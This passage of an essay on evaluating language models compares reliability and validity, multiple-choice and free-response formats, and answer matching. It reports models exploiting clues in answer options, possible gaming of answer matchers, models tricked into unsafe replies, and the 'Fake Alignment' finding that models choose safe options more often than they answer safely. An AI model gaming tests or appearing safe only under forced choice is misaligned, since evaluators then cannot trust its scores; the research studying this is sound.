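With these numbers, if A and B start at equal length, B is the better buy as long as its questions cost less than about 2.6 times as much as A's. A larger budget also favors B. Even if B's questions cost ten times as much, B overtakes A again if the budget is slightly more than four times as large, because A is already close to its ceiling and gains almost nothing from the extra money. Premise 4, that no affordable design gives both reliability and validity, may therefore be true for a university group and false for a large developer testing the same construct.

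The Spearman–Brown formula overestimates the gain in reliability from adding questions when one scorer marks everything. In the earlier example from generalizability theory, increasing the number of questions from 30 to 300 raised the coefficient only to 0.65, while Spearman–Brown predicts 0.93. If a single judge scores a longer version of B, it will probably be less reliable than the table shows.

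Real designers also have only a few dozen models to compare, so they know these correlations much less exactly. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it will rarely be enough to decide between closely matched designs.

### The attenuation paradox

The formula implies that raising reliability helps, or at worst does nothing, as long as the error-free correlation stays the same, but some ways of raising reliability lower that correlation.

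Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the problem to Harold Gulliksen, who worked out in 1945 that a test is most reliable when its questions correlate highly with one another and are equally hard, with about half the test takers passing each. But if the questions correlated perfectly, anyone who passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. These scores would be perfectly reliable, but they would only sort people into two groups. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954.

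The table shows the effect for a test of 100 questions, using a model like the one Ledyard Tucker applied to the problem in 1946. The model assumes that ability follows a normal distribution and that half the test takers pass each question. The first column gives the correlation between ability and the underlying tendency to pass a question. When the correlation is 1, everyone of above-average ability passes every question and everyone below average fails every question.

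| Link between each question and ability | Reliability | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The attenuation formula still holds in the last row. Reliability is 1, but the error-free correlation has dropped to 0.80 because the true score no longer separates an outstanding test taker from one slightly above average.

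Specialists disagreed about what to do about this. In *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Engelhard describes how Gulliksen left the paradox out of his 1950 textbook, while Frederick Davis denied any inconsistency between reliable questions and efficient measurement. Tucker accepted the result in theory but advised that "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high." The table partly supports Tucker's advice, because reliability and validity rise together between the first two rows, and only very consistent questions do harm.

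A simple remedy is to vary the difficulty of the questions. A hundred perfectly consistent questions, each requiring a different level of ability, would rank nearly everyone correctly. A benchmark of equally hard questions could run into the paradox if the models varied widely in ability, because most would either fail or pass nearly every question.

The paradox concerns particular ways of building a test and doesn't mean that reliable tests tend to be less valid. In reply to a teacher's question, ASCD's *What's Valid?*, an advice column for educators, said that neither this claim nor its reverse is true.

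### Narrow content and shared error

Choosing questions for consistency can also narrow what a test covers. Suppose safe advice depends equally on two skills, spotting an interaction and planning the follow-up, which correlate at 0.5 across models. The test is limited to 40 questions, and each question's random error has nine times the variance of either skill. In the third design below, the answer options also contain clues, which some models exploit better than others on every question. This ability has half the variance of either skill and is unrelated to both.

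| Design | Reliability | Error-free correlation | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions on each skill | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 40 questions on spotting interactions | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 20 on each skill, with clues in the options | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A designer who looked only at reliability would rank the three designs in exactly the wrong order.

The second design could arise unintentionally. Designers often refine a test by dropping the questions that correlate least with the total score. If the original pool has more questions on interactions than on follow-up, the total mostly reflects interactions, and the questions on follow-up will tend to be dropped first.

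Leonard Feldt, a specialist in educational measurement, asked in 1997 when validity can rise as reliability declines. According to the attenuation formula, this happens whenever the error-free correlation grows by a larger factor than √*r* shrinks. Replacing half the interaction questions with follow-up questions lowers √*r* by 3% and raises the error-free correlation by 15%, so the exchange is well worth making. Using more follow-up questions of the same quality in their place costs nothing extra, so this particular conflict comes from using reliability as the target and has little to do with money or the response format.

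The clues in the third design illustrate what Clifton (2020) considers the general source of such conflicts in *Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions*. Systematic error shared by many questions makes the answers to them more alike. This similarity raises the usual reliability coefficients, though it has nothing to do with the construct. Clifton finds that this can happen through the content, wording, difficulty, scoring and order of questions, and through the statistical analysis used to select them.

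Psychologists have proposed ways to limit this trade-off. In *Constructing Validity*, Clark and Watson (1995) recommend starting with an overly broad pool of questions and then aiming for moderate correlations between them rather than maximum consistency. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* describes an experiment in which a search algorithm assembled three 75-question versions of a health knowledge test, to compare selection for consistency with selection for coverage and to look for a compromise. Designers can therefore make coverage an explicit target if they first define what the construct includes.

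Clifton argues more broadly that test builders usually resolve these conflicts by sacrificing validity, even though they say they value it more. *Validity in Psychological Tests* supports this with a 2017 review by Flake and colleagues, which found that psychologists often offered reliability as their only evidence of construct validity. Both the claim and the review concern psychological questionnaires.

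Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996) suggest a plausible reason in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*. Estimating reliability follows a mathematical procedure and produces a number, which is easy to report and defend. Estimating validity takes judgement, and one new piece of negative evidence can undermine the estimate.

In the review by Bean and colleagues, far more benchmark papers offered some evidence of construct validity than used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Designers seem to get reliability by choosing exact-match scoring, without then measuring it. They may still be favouring reliability over validity, but they do so when they choose the format, before they have any coefficients to compare.

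### From one response to the real setting

A single validity coefficient does not show where a test loses information. Crooks and colleagues compare assessment to a chain of eight links, from administering the tasks to the effects of the resulting decisions. They argue that the weakest link limits validity, and that strengthening the others may be wasteful or even harmful. In 1999 the same three researchers based an argument about performance tests on three of the links.

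A claim about safe advice based on the warfarin test needs three links. Scoring connects a model's note to a mark. Generalization connects the marks on these particular notes to the average mark the model would get over all such notes. Extrapolation connects that average to how the model would advise real patients.

Multiple choice is strong at the first link and usually at the second, because short questions can cover many drug pairs. It is weaker at extrapolation. Linn and colleagues observe that nobody values filling in multiple-choice answers for its own sake, so these tests are useful mainly as indicators of other kinds of performance. Crooks and colleagues list overly constrained conditions among the threats to extrapolation.

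A simulated conversation with a patient should extrapolate better, because it includes more of what the real task requires. Its weak link is generalization, which Crooks and colleagues say can be threatened by having too few tasks. *Conceptualising and interpreting reliability* (2010), a British report on examinations, describes a Californian science assessment with the same pattern of error as the Navy's engine-room test. Students did five practical tasks, and three teachers marked each performance separately. The coefficient was 0.70, and according to the analysis, fewer markers and more tasks would raise it.

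The attenuation formula gives rough values for the last two links if its reliability figure reflects how scores vary when the questions change. For test A, generalization contributes √0.95, or 0.97, and extrapolation contributes 0.60. For test B, the figures are 0.84 and 0.85. Making A perfectly reliable would raise its validity by less than 0.02, which is the kind of wasted effort Crooks and colleagues have in mind. For B, however, the two links are about equally weak, so improving either would help, and the advice to focus on the weakest link is too simple.

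A high reliability coefficient supports less of this chain of inferences than people often assume. *Validation of educational assessments* lists agreement between raters and consistency between questions as evidence for the step from single observations to performance across the test domain. The step to real life needs other evidence, such as correlations with measures taken in a real setting or comparisons of experts with novices.

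Some attempts to strengthen one link weaken another. Crooks and colleagues warn that more objective scoring criteria often raise agreement between raters by narrowing what they score. Reading aloud, for example, involves accurate decoding, self-correction, fluency and expression. Two teachers counting misread words will agree more than two teachers judging expression, but a pupil who reads every word correctly in a monotone will get full marks on the count. A rubric for the warfarin note could have the same problem if it checks for the blood test and its date but not whether the patient could follow the advice.

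According to *Conceptualising and interpreting reliability*, early research on British attitudes to examinations suggested that the public was intolerant of differences between markers but fairly tolerant of luck in which topics came up. People seemed to regard this luck as inherent in testing, although a longer exam would reduce it. Benchmark designers who worry mainly about inconsistent judges may similarly overlook how much scores depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to include.

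### Validity without agreement

Under the attenuation formula, validity requires some reliability, because a reliability of zero gives a validity of zero. In 1994, the education researcher Pamela Moss argued that there can be validity without reliability, if reliability means agreement between readers who mark separately and know nothing about the student. Informed readers might reach a sounder judgement by discussing a whole body of work, and a disagreement could prompt them to look at the work again.

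Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that whether validity is possible without reliability depends on how reliability is defined. It is possible if reliability means only particular coefficients, such as the correlation between raters, but not if reliability means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended inference. In Mislevy's view, a conclusion drawn from misleading or unrepresentative evidence is not valid even if it happens to be correct.

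A small example shows that both are partly right. Suppose one pharmacist marks the warfarin notes only for medical accuracy and another only for whether a patient could follow them. If the two qualities are unrelated, the marks will have a correlation of zero. Yet the average of the two marks could be an excellent measure of safe advice, and the same pair might reproduce it almost exactly a month later. The correlation between the pharmacists is the wrong coefficient here because they have different roles and aren't interchangeable. A better check would be to give the same two roles to another pair and compare the averages.

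Disagreement between markers who are supposed to be interchangeable is harder to accept. *Conceptualising and interpreting reliability* reanalyses a French study in which about 30 teachers marked economics and social science essays from the *baccalauréat*, the national school-leaving exam. The teachers did not differ significantly in overall strictness, but some found an essay superficial while others found the same essay well supported and convincing. A single teacher's mark had a margin of error of nearly 5 points out of 20. Averaging all the teachers' marks raised the reliability coefficient to 0.97, though with only six essays this is little more than an illustration. The average was stable even though it combined contradictory opinions, so the high coefficient did not mean that the teachers agreed on what makes a good essay.

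Moss's approach would have the teachers discuss the essays instead of averaging their marks. The three psychiatrists in Jafari's study, whose safety ratings agreed less than chance would predict, could do the same. They might discover that they had pictured different patients, or that one had noticed a risk the others missed, and their joint verdict could be better than any of the separate ratings. But a developer who wants to use that verdict still needs to know whether three other psychiatrists would reach the same one after an equally careful discussion.

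## Choosing an answer and producing one on knowledge questions

Premise 3 is that constrained formats capture less of the construct than free responses do. Knowledge questions offer the cleanest test of it because an evaluator can ask the same question with and without answer options and score both versions with one answer key. People seldom give a language model four answers to choose from, so Chandak and colleagues take the construct to be the ability to produce a correct answer. They measured how well multiple choice captures that ability, and whether answer matching, in which a second model compares a free response with a reference answer, captures it better.

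### What the options give away

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on options from questions it had not trained on. The last column of the table gives its score on a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, to account for the different numbers of options.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Distance from chance to perfect |
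|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

Some clues to the correct option are easy to spot. In an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when a gas expands, nine of the ten options are in joules per kelvin, and the correct one is "0" with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option lists far more cell parts than any other.

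MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This lowers the expected score from blind guessing, but it seems to have left clues that a trained model can find. Attempts to remove clues can also fail. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Models given only the options, without special training, do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

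The options can also help a model that has read the question. When Gemma 3 27B got the entropy question without options, it answered 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is the change for the gas alone. The correct total is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A model that calculates 2.89 when given the options won't find it among them, and may then look for its mistake or pick the odd one out.

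In both cases the model has to separate the correct answer from the distractors, and it can use any feature that distinguishes them. Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of the tasks by imagining perfect solvers. A perfect checker, which can tell whether any given answer is right, could solve every multiple-choice question by checking the options in turn. A perfect chooser could not check answers, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is right. If "kidney stones" were its only option, it would choose that whether or not it was right.

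Producing an answer may be easier than checking one if a question has many correct answers. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be hard to decide whether two networks that someone else drew have the same structure. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. The argument that multiple choice makes a task easier is therefore strongest for questions with few correct answers, which include most factual ones.

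### Agreement with correct answers

MATH, a set of competition problems, allows a direct test because software can reliably check a number or formula against the stored answer. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, write free responses to the hardest problems, then compared the software's verdict on each response with the results of several other methods. The table gives their agreement as Scott's pi, a chance-corrected coefficient that treats the two scorers as interchangeable.

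| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option the model finds most likely as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as an answer matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as an answer matcher | 0.98 |

About 85% of the mismatches for ordinary multiple choice were false positives, where the model picked the right option but gave a wrong free response. Since its free responses were correct about 52% of the time, these figures imply that the two formats gave different results on roughly a third of the problems. The model succeeded only with the options on about 29% of all problems, and only without them on about 5%. Blind guessing among four options would account for 12 of the 29 points. Chance variation between runs can't explain most of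 the rest, because it would produce mismatches in both directions.

When the model judges each option separately, it must accept the right one and reject all the others. Average accuracy with this method was about 50%, almost the same as with free responses, but a pi of 0.43 implies that the two methods disagreed on nearly 30% of the problems. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have thought the methods equivalent.

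The two results for DeepSeek-V3 show how much a reference answer helps. When it acted as a judge, it had to work out whether the response was correct, which is nearly as hard as solving the problem. Matching only required it to check whether two answers were the same, and a much smaller model did that almost as well. MATH doesn't need answer matching, since software can already grade its answers, but the results on it show that the matchers are accurate on answers of this kind.

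Answers in ordinary language needed human graders, so two people graded about 800 free responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and about 800 to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The responses came from four models, including GPT-4o. The graders could search the web and use calculators, and they accepted numerical answers within 1% of the reference. Recent matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, while multiple choice and judges without a reference agreed with them much less.

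Neither human grader was an expert in every subject, so both compared each response with the reference answer. This favours answer matching in the comparison, because the matcher did the same task as the graders and a judge without the reference did not. If a reference answer is wrong, the graders and the matcher will agree on the wrong mark. The study is good evidence that models can replace people at matching, but it can't show that the reference answers are correct.

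### Lower scores and changed rankings

Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 percentage points when models had to produce their own answers instead of choosing from four options, and the best model scored about 60%. The comparison used only the 126 questions that both graders considered answerable without options, so vague questions probably explain little of the fall. Guessing explains more, because a model that knows 60% of the answers would score about 70% by guessing the rest. Correcting the multiple-choice score for guessing would remove about half of a 20-point fall.

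Newer models show a smaller but clear difference. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 11 leading models on the same GPQA Diamond questions in multiple-choice and free-response formats, with a panel of language models grading the free responses. Average accuracy fell from 66% with multiple choice to 51% with free response, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. A model that knew 51% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 63%, so guessing could account for all but 3 points of the average fall. The same calculation leaves about 8 points of the fall in the best score unexplained.

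All 18 models that answered the free-response version failed the same 10 of the 79 questions for which the panel had graded every response. The multiple-choice version had almost no questions that all of them failed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* attributes this difference to the open format. Some of the 10 may instead have wrong reference answers or be unclear without their options, since such flaws tend to be more common among questions that every model fails.

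Chandak and colleagues found that removing the answer options changed the rankings of 17 models as well as lowering their scores, which matters to someone who only wants to know which model is better. Commercial models tuned for conversation, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to rise. On MMLU-Pro, R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably. The matcher doesn't seem to be responsible, because swapping it for another caused no significant changes. Small changes in rank on GPQA Diamond mean little, because the standard error of a 60% score on 126 questions is over 4 points, but some of the shifts were statistically significant.

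*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports the opposite result. It covers 850 news questions from a single day in April 2026, each asked with and without answer options. Accuracy fell without the options, by about 15% for GPT-5 and by different amounts for other chatbots, but the ranking was identical whichever grader scored the free responses. Whether the format changes a ranking therefore depends on which models an evaluator compares and how close their scores are.

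### Whether models use the clues

Chandak and colleagues accept that a test can contain clues a model never uses, and their own results give reason for caution. Given only MMLU-Pro's options, Qwen3-4B scored 41% after training on them, but 23% when it was simply asked to choose. Most of its advantage over guessing came from learning what this benchmark's correct options tend to look like, which a model would learn only by training on similar material.

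Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) take the objection further in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave 12 models the options without the question, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, the school science test. To find out how, they read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models. Some relied on superficial features, such as one number being "messier" than the others, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question had been. A model's guess at an ARC question matched the original 83% of the time when it then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

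The same approach is possible with the warfarin options. Someone who sees only "a blood clot", "bleeding", "kidney stones" and "loss of hearing" might guess that the question is about a drug that affects clotting. That guess takes some medical knowledge, so choosing "bleeding" would involve more than pattern-matching.

Reasoning before answering raised the models' accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they had the question, but in only 15 when they had just the options. Longer reasoning barely improved the options-only scores. If reasoning mainly helped models exploit clues, it would probably have raised those scores more. The written reasoning may not describe how a model reached its answer, which limits what it can prove. Balepur and colleagues planted duplicate, nonsensical and false options in 42 questions, and in every case the models either mentioned the change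 or switched their answer. They treat the reasoning as soft evidence, which seems fair.

The researchers' best example of a real flaw is a question about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options, it chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it used the same strategy and wrongly chose the glass bottle. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore help designers find and repair bad questions.

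This reply supports multiple choice as a test of knowledge more than as a test of producing answers, because a model that works out the missing question from the options is still using information a real user would not provide.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, examined that difference in 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Let *a* be a model's accuracy with *k* options and *f* its accuracy when it answers freely. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, *a* will equal *f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*. Their measure of exploitation is the excess over this, which they write as

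*E* = (*a* − 1/*k*) − *f*(*k* − 1)/*k*

Earlier, two imaginary models each scored 70% on warfarin questions with four options. The model that could name 60% of the dangers and guessed the rest has an *E* of 0. The model that could name only 40% but ruled out two options on every other question has an *E* of 0.15, or 15 extra correct answers per 100 questions.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The difference was larger for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. Calculating something slightly wrong and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases where reasoning models were right with the options and wrong without them.

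Strict scoring may account for some of this difference. Raman and colleagues scored free responses with a fixed program that penalised a number with too many digits if the extra digits were wrong. Such a rule can reject answers that a person would accept. The falls of about 15 points on GPQA Diamond and in the news study, which both used more flexible graders, are probably closer to what an evaluator should expect from current models.

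The more useful finding is that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-response accuracy if a model reasoned before seeing the options and then gave its letter immediately. On the warfarin question, it would work out what the two drugs do together before reading "bleeding". This is easy to arrange, but most reasoning models can't answer without more reasoning, so they can go back over the options. For those models, replacing the correct option with "no other option is correct" on some questions makes elimination less reliable. This change lowered accuracy by 2 to 15 points for most models. Rotating the options evens out order effects, and with reasoning it gave the highest accuracy in seven of eight combinations in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), but the model still sees every option.

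### What short answers leave out

Answer matching removes the options, so questions like "Which of the following is correct?" no longer make sense. Other questions still make sense but may have several good answers, only one of which was among the options.

Chandak and colleagues removed such questions in stages. A language model judged 5,500 of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro answerable without options. The human graders then reviewed 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and agreed that 493 were specific and had a single correct answer. These results suggest that somewhat less than a third of the original questions would survive both steps. In GPQA Diamond, 126 of 198 questions survived. In both benchmarks, the single correct answer to a surviving question could still be worded in many ways.

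Questions with numerical answers, which are common in mathematics, physics and engineering, were usually kept, but law, history and psychology lost a large share of their questions. A benchmark that began as a test of broad academic knowledge therefore becomes more of a science and mathematics test, which is another form of construct under-representation.

The same thing could happen within one subject. If designers kept only questions with one answer, a drug benchmark could include "What is the main danger of combining these drugs?" but not "What should the doctor do?", since choosing another antibiotic and testing the patient's clotting early are both defensible. The benchmark would then test whether models can name dangers, but not whether they know what to do about them. Its scores might be reliable and accurate, but they would no longer support a claim about safe advice.

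Filtering the questions also affected the rankings. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably on the unfiltered version of MMLU-Pro but not on the filtered one. Some of the unfiltered questions were unfair without their answer options, so the filtered ranking is probably fairer. But it covers different material, and the two models could also have fallen because they are weaker in the subjects from which the filter removed many questions.

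Designers can write questions that have short answers from the start. Jason Wei and colleagues did this for SimpleQA (2024), which tests short factual answers, and BrowseComp (2025), which tests models that browse the web. According to Chandak and colleagues, the question writers were told to ask for "single, indisputable, short answers that would not change over time". Kelly set almost the same condition in 1914, although he also supplied the answer options.

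Requiring each SimpleQA question to have one short answer avoids discarding questions afterwards, but it also limits what the test can include. This limit matters little for SimpleQA because short-answer questions suit its narrow construct, which is whether a model can recall isolated facts. The same questions would be poor evidence that a model can write an accurate account of a disputed event, since much of that skill is deciding what to include and how certain to sound.

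BrowseComp shows that a complex task can have a short answer. A model might have to search many pages to find a two-word name, which a matcher can check quickly. The score then depends on planning and searching as well as recall. It does not record how the model reached the name, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful search. Constraining only the final answer may lose much less of the construct than constraining the whole task.

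Another remedy is to give the matcher a list of acceptable answers. For the doctor's question, the list could include a different antibiotic and an early blood test. This works if experts can list the alternatives in advance, but they will again disagree about which ones belong. Chandak and colleagues exclude translation, summarisation and proofs from answer matching because correct answers to these tasks can take too many forms.

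Cost is a smaller obstacle to answer matching than it seems. In the comparison of 17 models, answer matching with some matchers cost less than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options, and the extra text cost more than running the matcher. The models typically tried to solve the problem first, and if their result was not among the options, they started again or examined the options one by one.

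A developer might still find ways to exploit a matcher. A model could give several answers at once, or one so vague that it seems to match. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matcher-based ones. A model that did well only with the matcher would be suspect.

### Pupils who took both formats

Educational researchers have compared the two formats for decades, with results more favorable to multiple choice. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-graders tests of mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Each set of questions came in three formats: written answers, ordinary multiple choice, and a version named after Clyde Coombs in which pupils mark the options they think are wrong. After allowing for differences in error and scale, Traub and Fisher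 found no evidence that the formats measured different attributes in mathematics. In verbal comprehension, written answers measured something different from both kinds of multiple choice.

With 199 pupils, the study could have missed a small difference in mathematics, but later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) cites a synthesis by Michael Rodriguez in which the average correlation between formats was close to 1 when both used the same question. *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment* (Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor, 2007) quotes Rodriguez's answer to whether the formats measure the same thinking: "They do if we write them to do so."

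Schult and Sparfeldt estimated reliability using results from two international tests of fourth-graders, with 119,413 children taking a reading test in 2006 and 160,922 taking a mathematics test in 2007. Overall, multiple-choice and written answers were about equally reliable in reading, and written answers were somewhat more reliable in mathematics. Multiple choice was more precise for children of roughly average ability, and written answers were more precise for very weak and very strong ones. The researchers suspect this is because the tests had too few very easy and very hard multiple-choice questions.

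The only evidence on validity came from the German children, 7,581 in reading and 5,111 in mathematics, whose scores were compared with their school grades. Multiple-choice and written scores both correlated with grades at about 0.5, differing by 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. For the top quarter of readers, adding written questions to a multiple-choice test raised the correlation by 0.06 more than adding further multiple-choice questions did, so the format may matter more for stronger students.

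These small differences are a lower bound, as Schult and Sparfeldt acknowledge, because the designers of both tests wanted each test to measure one dimension and often dropped questions that fitted badly in trials. A written question that tested something multiple choice can't measure would have been a likely candidate for removal.

The case for multiple choice is stronger when time is short. Schult and Sparfeldt describe a study by Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1994) of 18,462 American students taking an advanced chemistry exam. Multiple choice gave between 8 and 19 times as much information per minute as written answers, depending on a student's ability. Information here is a statistical term for one divided by the square of a score's standard error. On a later computerised science test, the ratio was at most 2, and written answers did better in one of the six comparisons. Much of the advantage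 in chemistry probably came from the length of the exam's written tasks.

Hollingworth and colleagues mention that, on the advanced exams, students' multiple-choice scores correlated more closely with their written scores than the written scores did with one another. The attenuation formula shows how this can happen. If the written part has a reliability of 0.5, two such parts will correlate at 0.5. If multiple choice has a reliability of 0.9 and its true scores correlate with the written ones at 0.9, the two formats will correlate at 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.60. Multiple choice would then predict a student's next essay score better than a previous essay would, even though an essay tests essay writing more directly.

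### From pupils to models

Pupils who know more chemistry usually do better on both multiple-choice and free-response questions, because they have learned the subject in similar ways and few have practised one format much more than the other. Skill with a format can vary more among models than among pupils, because one developer might tune a model for conversation and another for multiple-choice benchmarks. This could explain why commercial chat models ranked higher on free responses, though Chandak and colleagues did not test that explanation.

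Clues in the options are also a bigger problem when a model takes the test. A pupil may notice that the longest answer is often correct, but a model trained on thousands of questions from the same source can learn patterns too faint for anyone to notice and use them on new questions. If a developer's training data includes such questions, the model's score can rise without any gain in knowledge.

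Multiple-choice questions largely lose their advantage per minute when models take the test. That advantage comes from the time people need to write, and models don't get tired or need an examination hall. Human marking was the other large expense. Hollingworth and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate that testing science with practical tasks would cost about $102 per student for a reliability of at least 0.80. For questions with one reference answer, a program that compares responses with the reference avoids the expense of human marking.

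Even if the two formats ranked models identically, as in the news study, multiple choice could mislead anyone who needs to know how much a model knows in absolute terms. Scores from the two formats could correlate perfectly while every multiple-choice score was 15 points too high. A hospital deciding whether a model knows enough about drug interactions needs to know how many dangerous ones it can name without being given a list.

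Unlike studies of models, studies of pupils compare both formats with an outcome outside the test. The nearest equivalent for models is in *Check The Scoreboard*, which compares several ways of scoring multiple choice with the rankings in LLM Arena, where users vote for the replies they prefer. A scheme that tells a model when it is wrong and lets it try again predicted those rankings best, ahead of the usual one point per correct answer. Changing the scoring rules can therefore bring multiple-choice results closer to what users value. The comparison included no free-response test, so it can't show whether removing the options would have predicted the rankings even better.

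## Safety properties in forced choices and in observed behaviour

A model that can name bleeding as the danger of warfarin without seeing any options may still fail to warn a patient who only asks whether to take her new tablets with food. Many safety properties, such as honesty, fairness and refusing to help with a crime, are tendencies to act, and a model can pick the right act from a list without performing it when there is no list.

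Suppose a designer turns the patient's message into a multiple-choice item with four possible replies, one of which asks what other medicines she takes. Many models would pick that reply because it looks the most careful. In the conversation, a model would have to think of asking on its own. The item measures whether a model can recognise safe conduct, which is a different construct from whether it acts safely, and better distractors would not change that.

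A forced choice also excludes some of the behaviour that matters. Outside a test, a model can refuse, hedge, ask a question or argue both sides. The designer can add some of these as options, but an option such as "I would need to know more" also gives the model a hint.

A test that records only a model's most likely choice can also miss how often the model behaves unsafely. If a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, such a test may record the safe option every time. An evaluator observing conversations would need about 150 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

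These are reasons to expect constrained formats to miss more of the construct (premise 3) when they test conduct than when they test knowledge. Several studies have compared forced choices with freer answers or with behaviour.

### Political values

The Political Compass Test is a public questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as that all authority should be questioned. Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, strongly or not, with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

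Röttger and colleagues gave 10 models the propositions and options without telling them to choose. The most compliant model gave a usable answer 76% of the time, and four models, including three versions of GPT, never did. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63 argued both sides and 6 refused outright. When the prompt added that the user would lose their job unless the model picked an option, GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 still gave almost no usable answers. The questionnaire therefore can't place GPT-4, and its placement of GPT-3.5 is based on answers the model rarely gives unless pressed.

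They then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the questionnaire but mostly disagreed in its texts. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

This one-sided pattern suggests that part of the difference has little to do with politics. The models may tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In an earlier study by Hartmann and colleagues, which Röttger and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the propositions were negated, which fits this explanation. But the writing prompts could also have pushed the models towards disagreement, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

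The forced-choice answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Röttger and colleagues turned off random sampling and tried ten wordings of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral contradicted itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. Each model's position on the compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the free texts, the models contradicted themselves on fewer propositions, 10 for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5, although those prompts differed more from one another. The models disagreed with most propositions when they wrote freely, which left less room for contradictions. The results are therefore weak evidence that free responses are more stable, but fairly strong evidence that forcing a choice did not make the answers more stable.

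Forcing a choice also did little to improve agreement between scorers, which was already high for free-text responses. Two of the researchers labelled 200 of these responses as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and differed on only five (a kappa of 0.93). GPT-4, which labelled the rest, matched the human labels at least 99% of the time. Scoring was easy partly because the prompt required a clear stance, so this test also excluded the hedging that most of these models show by default.

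*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices miss open-ended stances, but still uses the questionnaire because it is consistent and practical for large comparisons. In support, it cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across several political questionnaires. If those questionnaires also use fixed choices, Campbell and Fiske would count their agreement as closer to reliability than to validity, because the methods are so similar. The models in Röttger's comparison date from January 2024 or earlier, and newer models may answer more consistently. That would make the questionnaire more reliable without showing that it predicts what models write for users.

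### Safe options and safe answers

Models usually score higher on knowledge questions when they can choose from options. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, found the reverse for safety questions. They wrote questions on fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and civic virtue, many with a misleading scenario meant to draw out a bad reply. For the multiple-choice version, they took safe options from well-behaved models and unsafe ones from models they had tricked into misbehaving. They gave both versions to 14 models, along with 100 science questions in both formats as a control. The table shows five of the models and the average of all 14.

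| Model | Science, choice | Science, open | Safety, choice | Safety, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude | 89% | 96% | 85% | 99% |
| Vicuna-33B | 79% | 91% | 57% | 85% |
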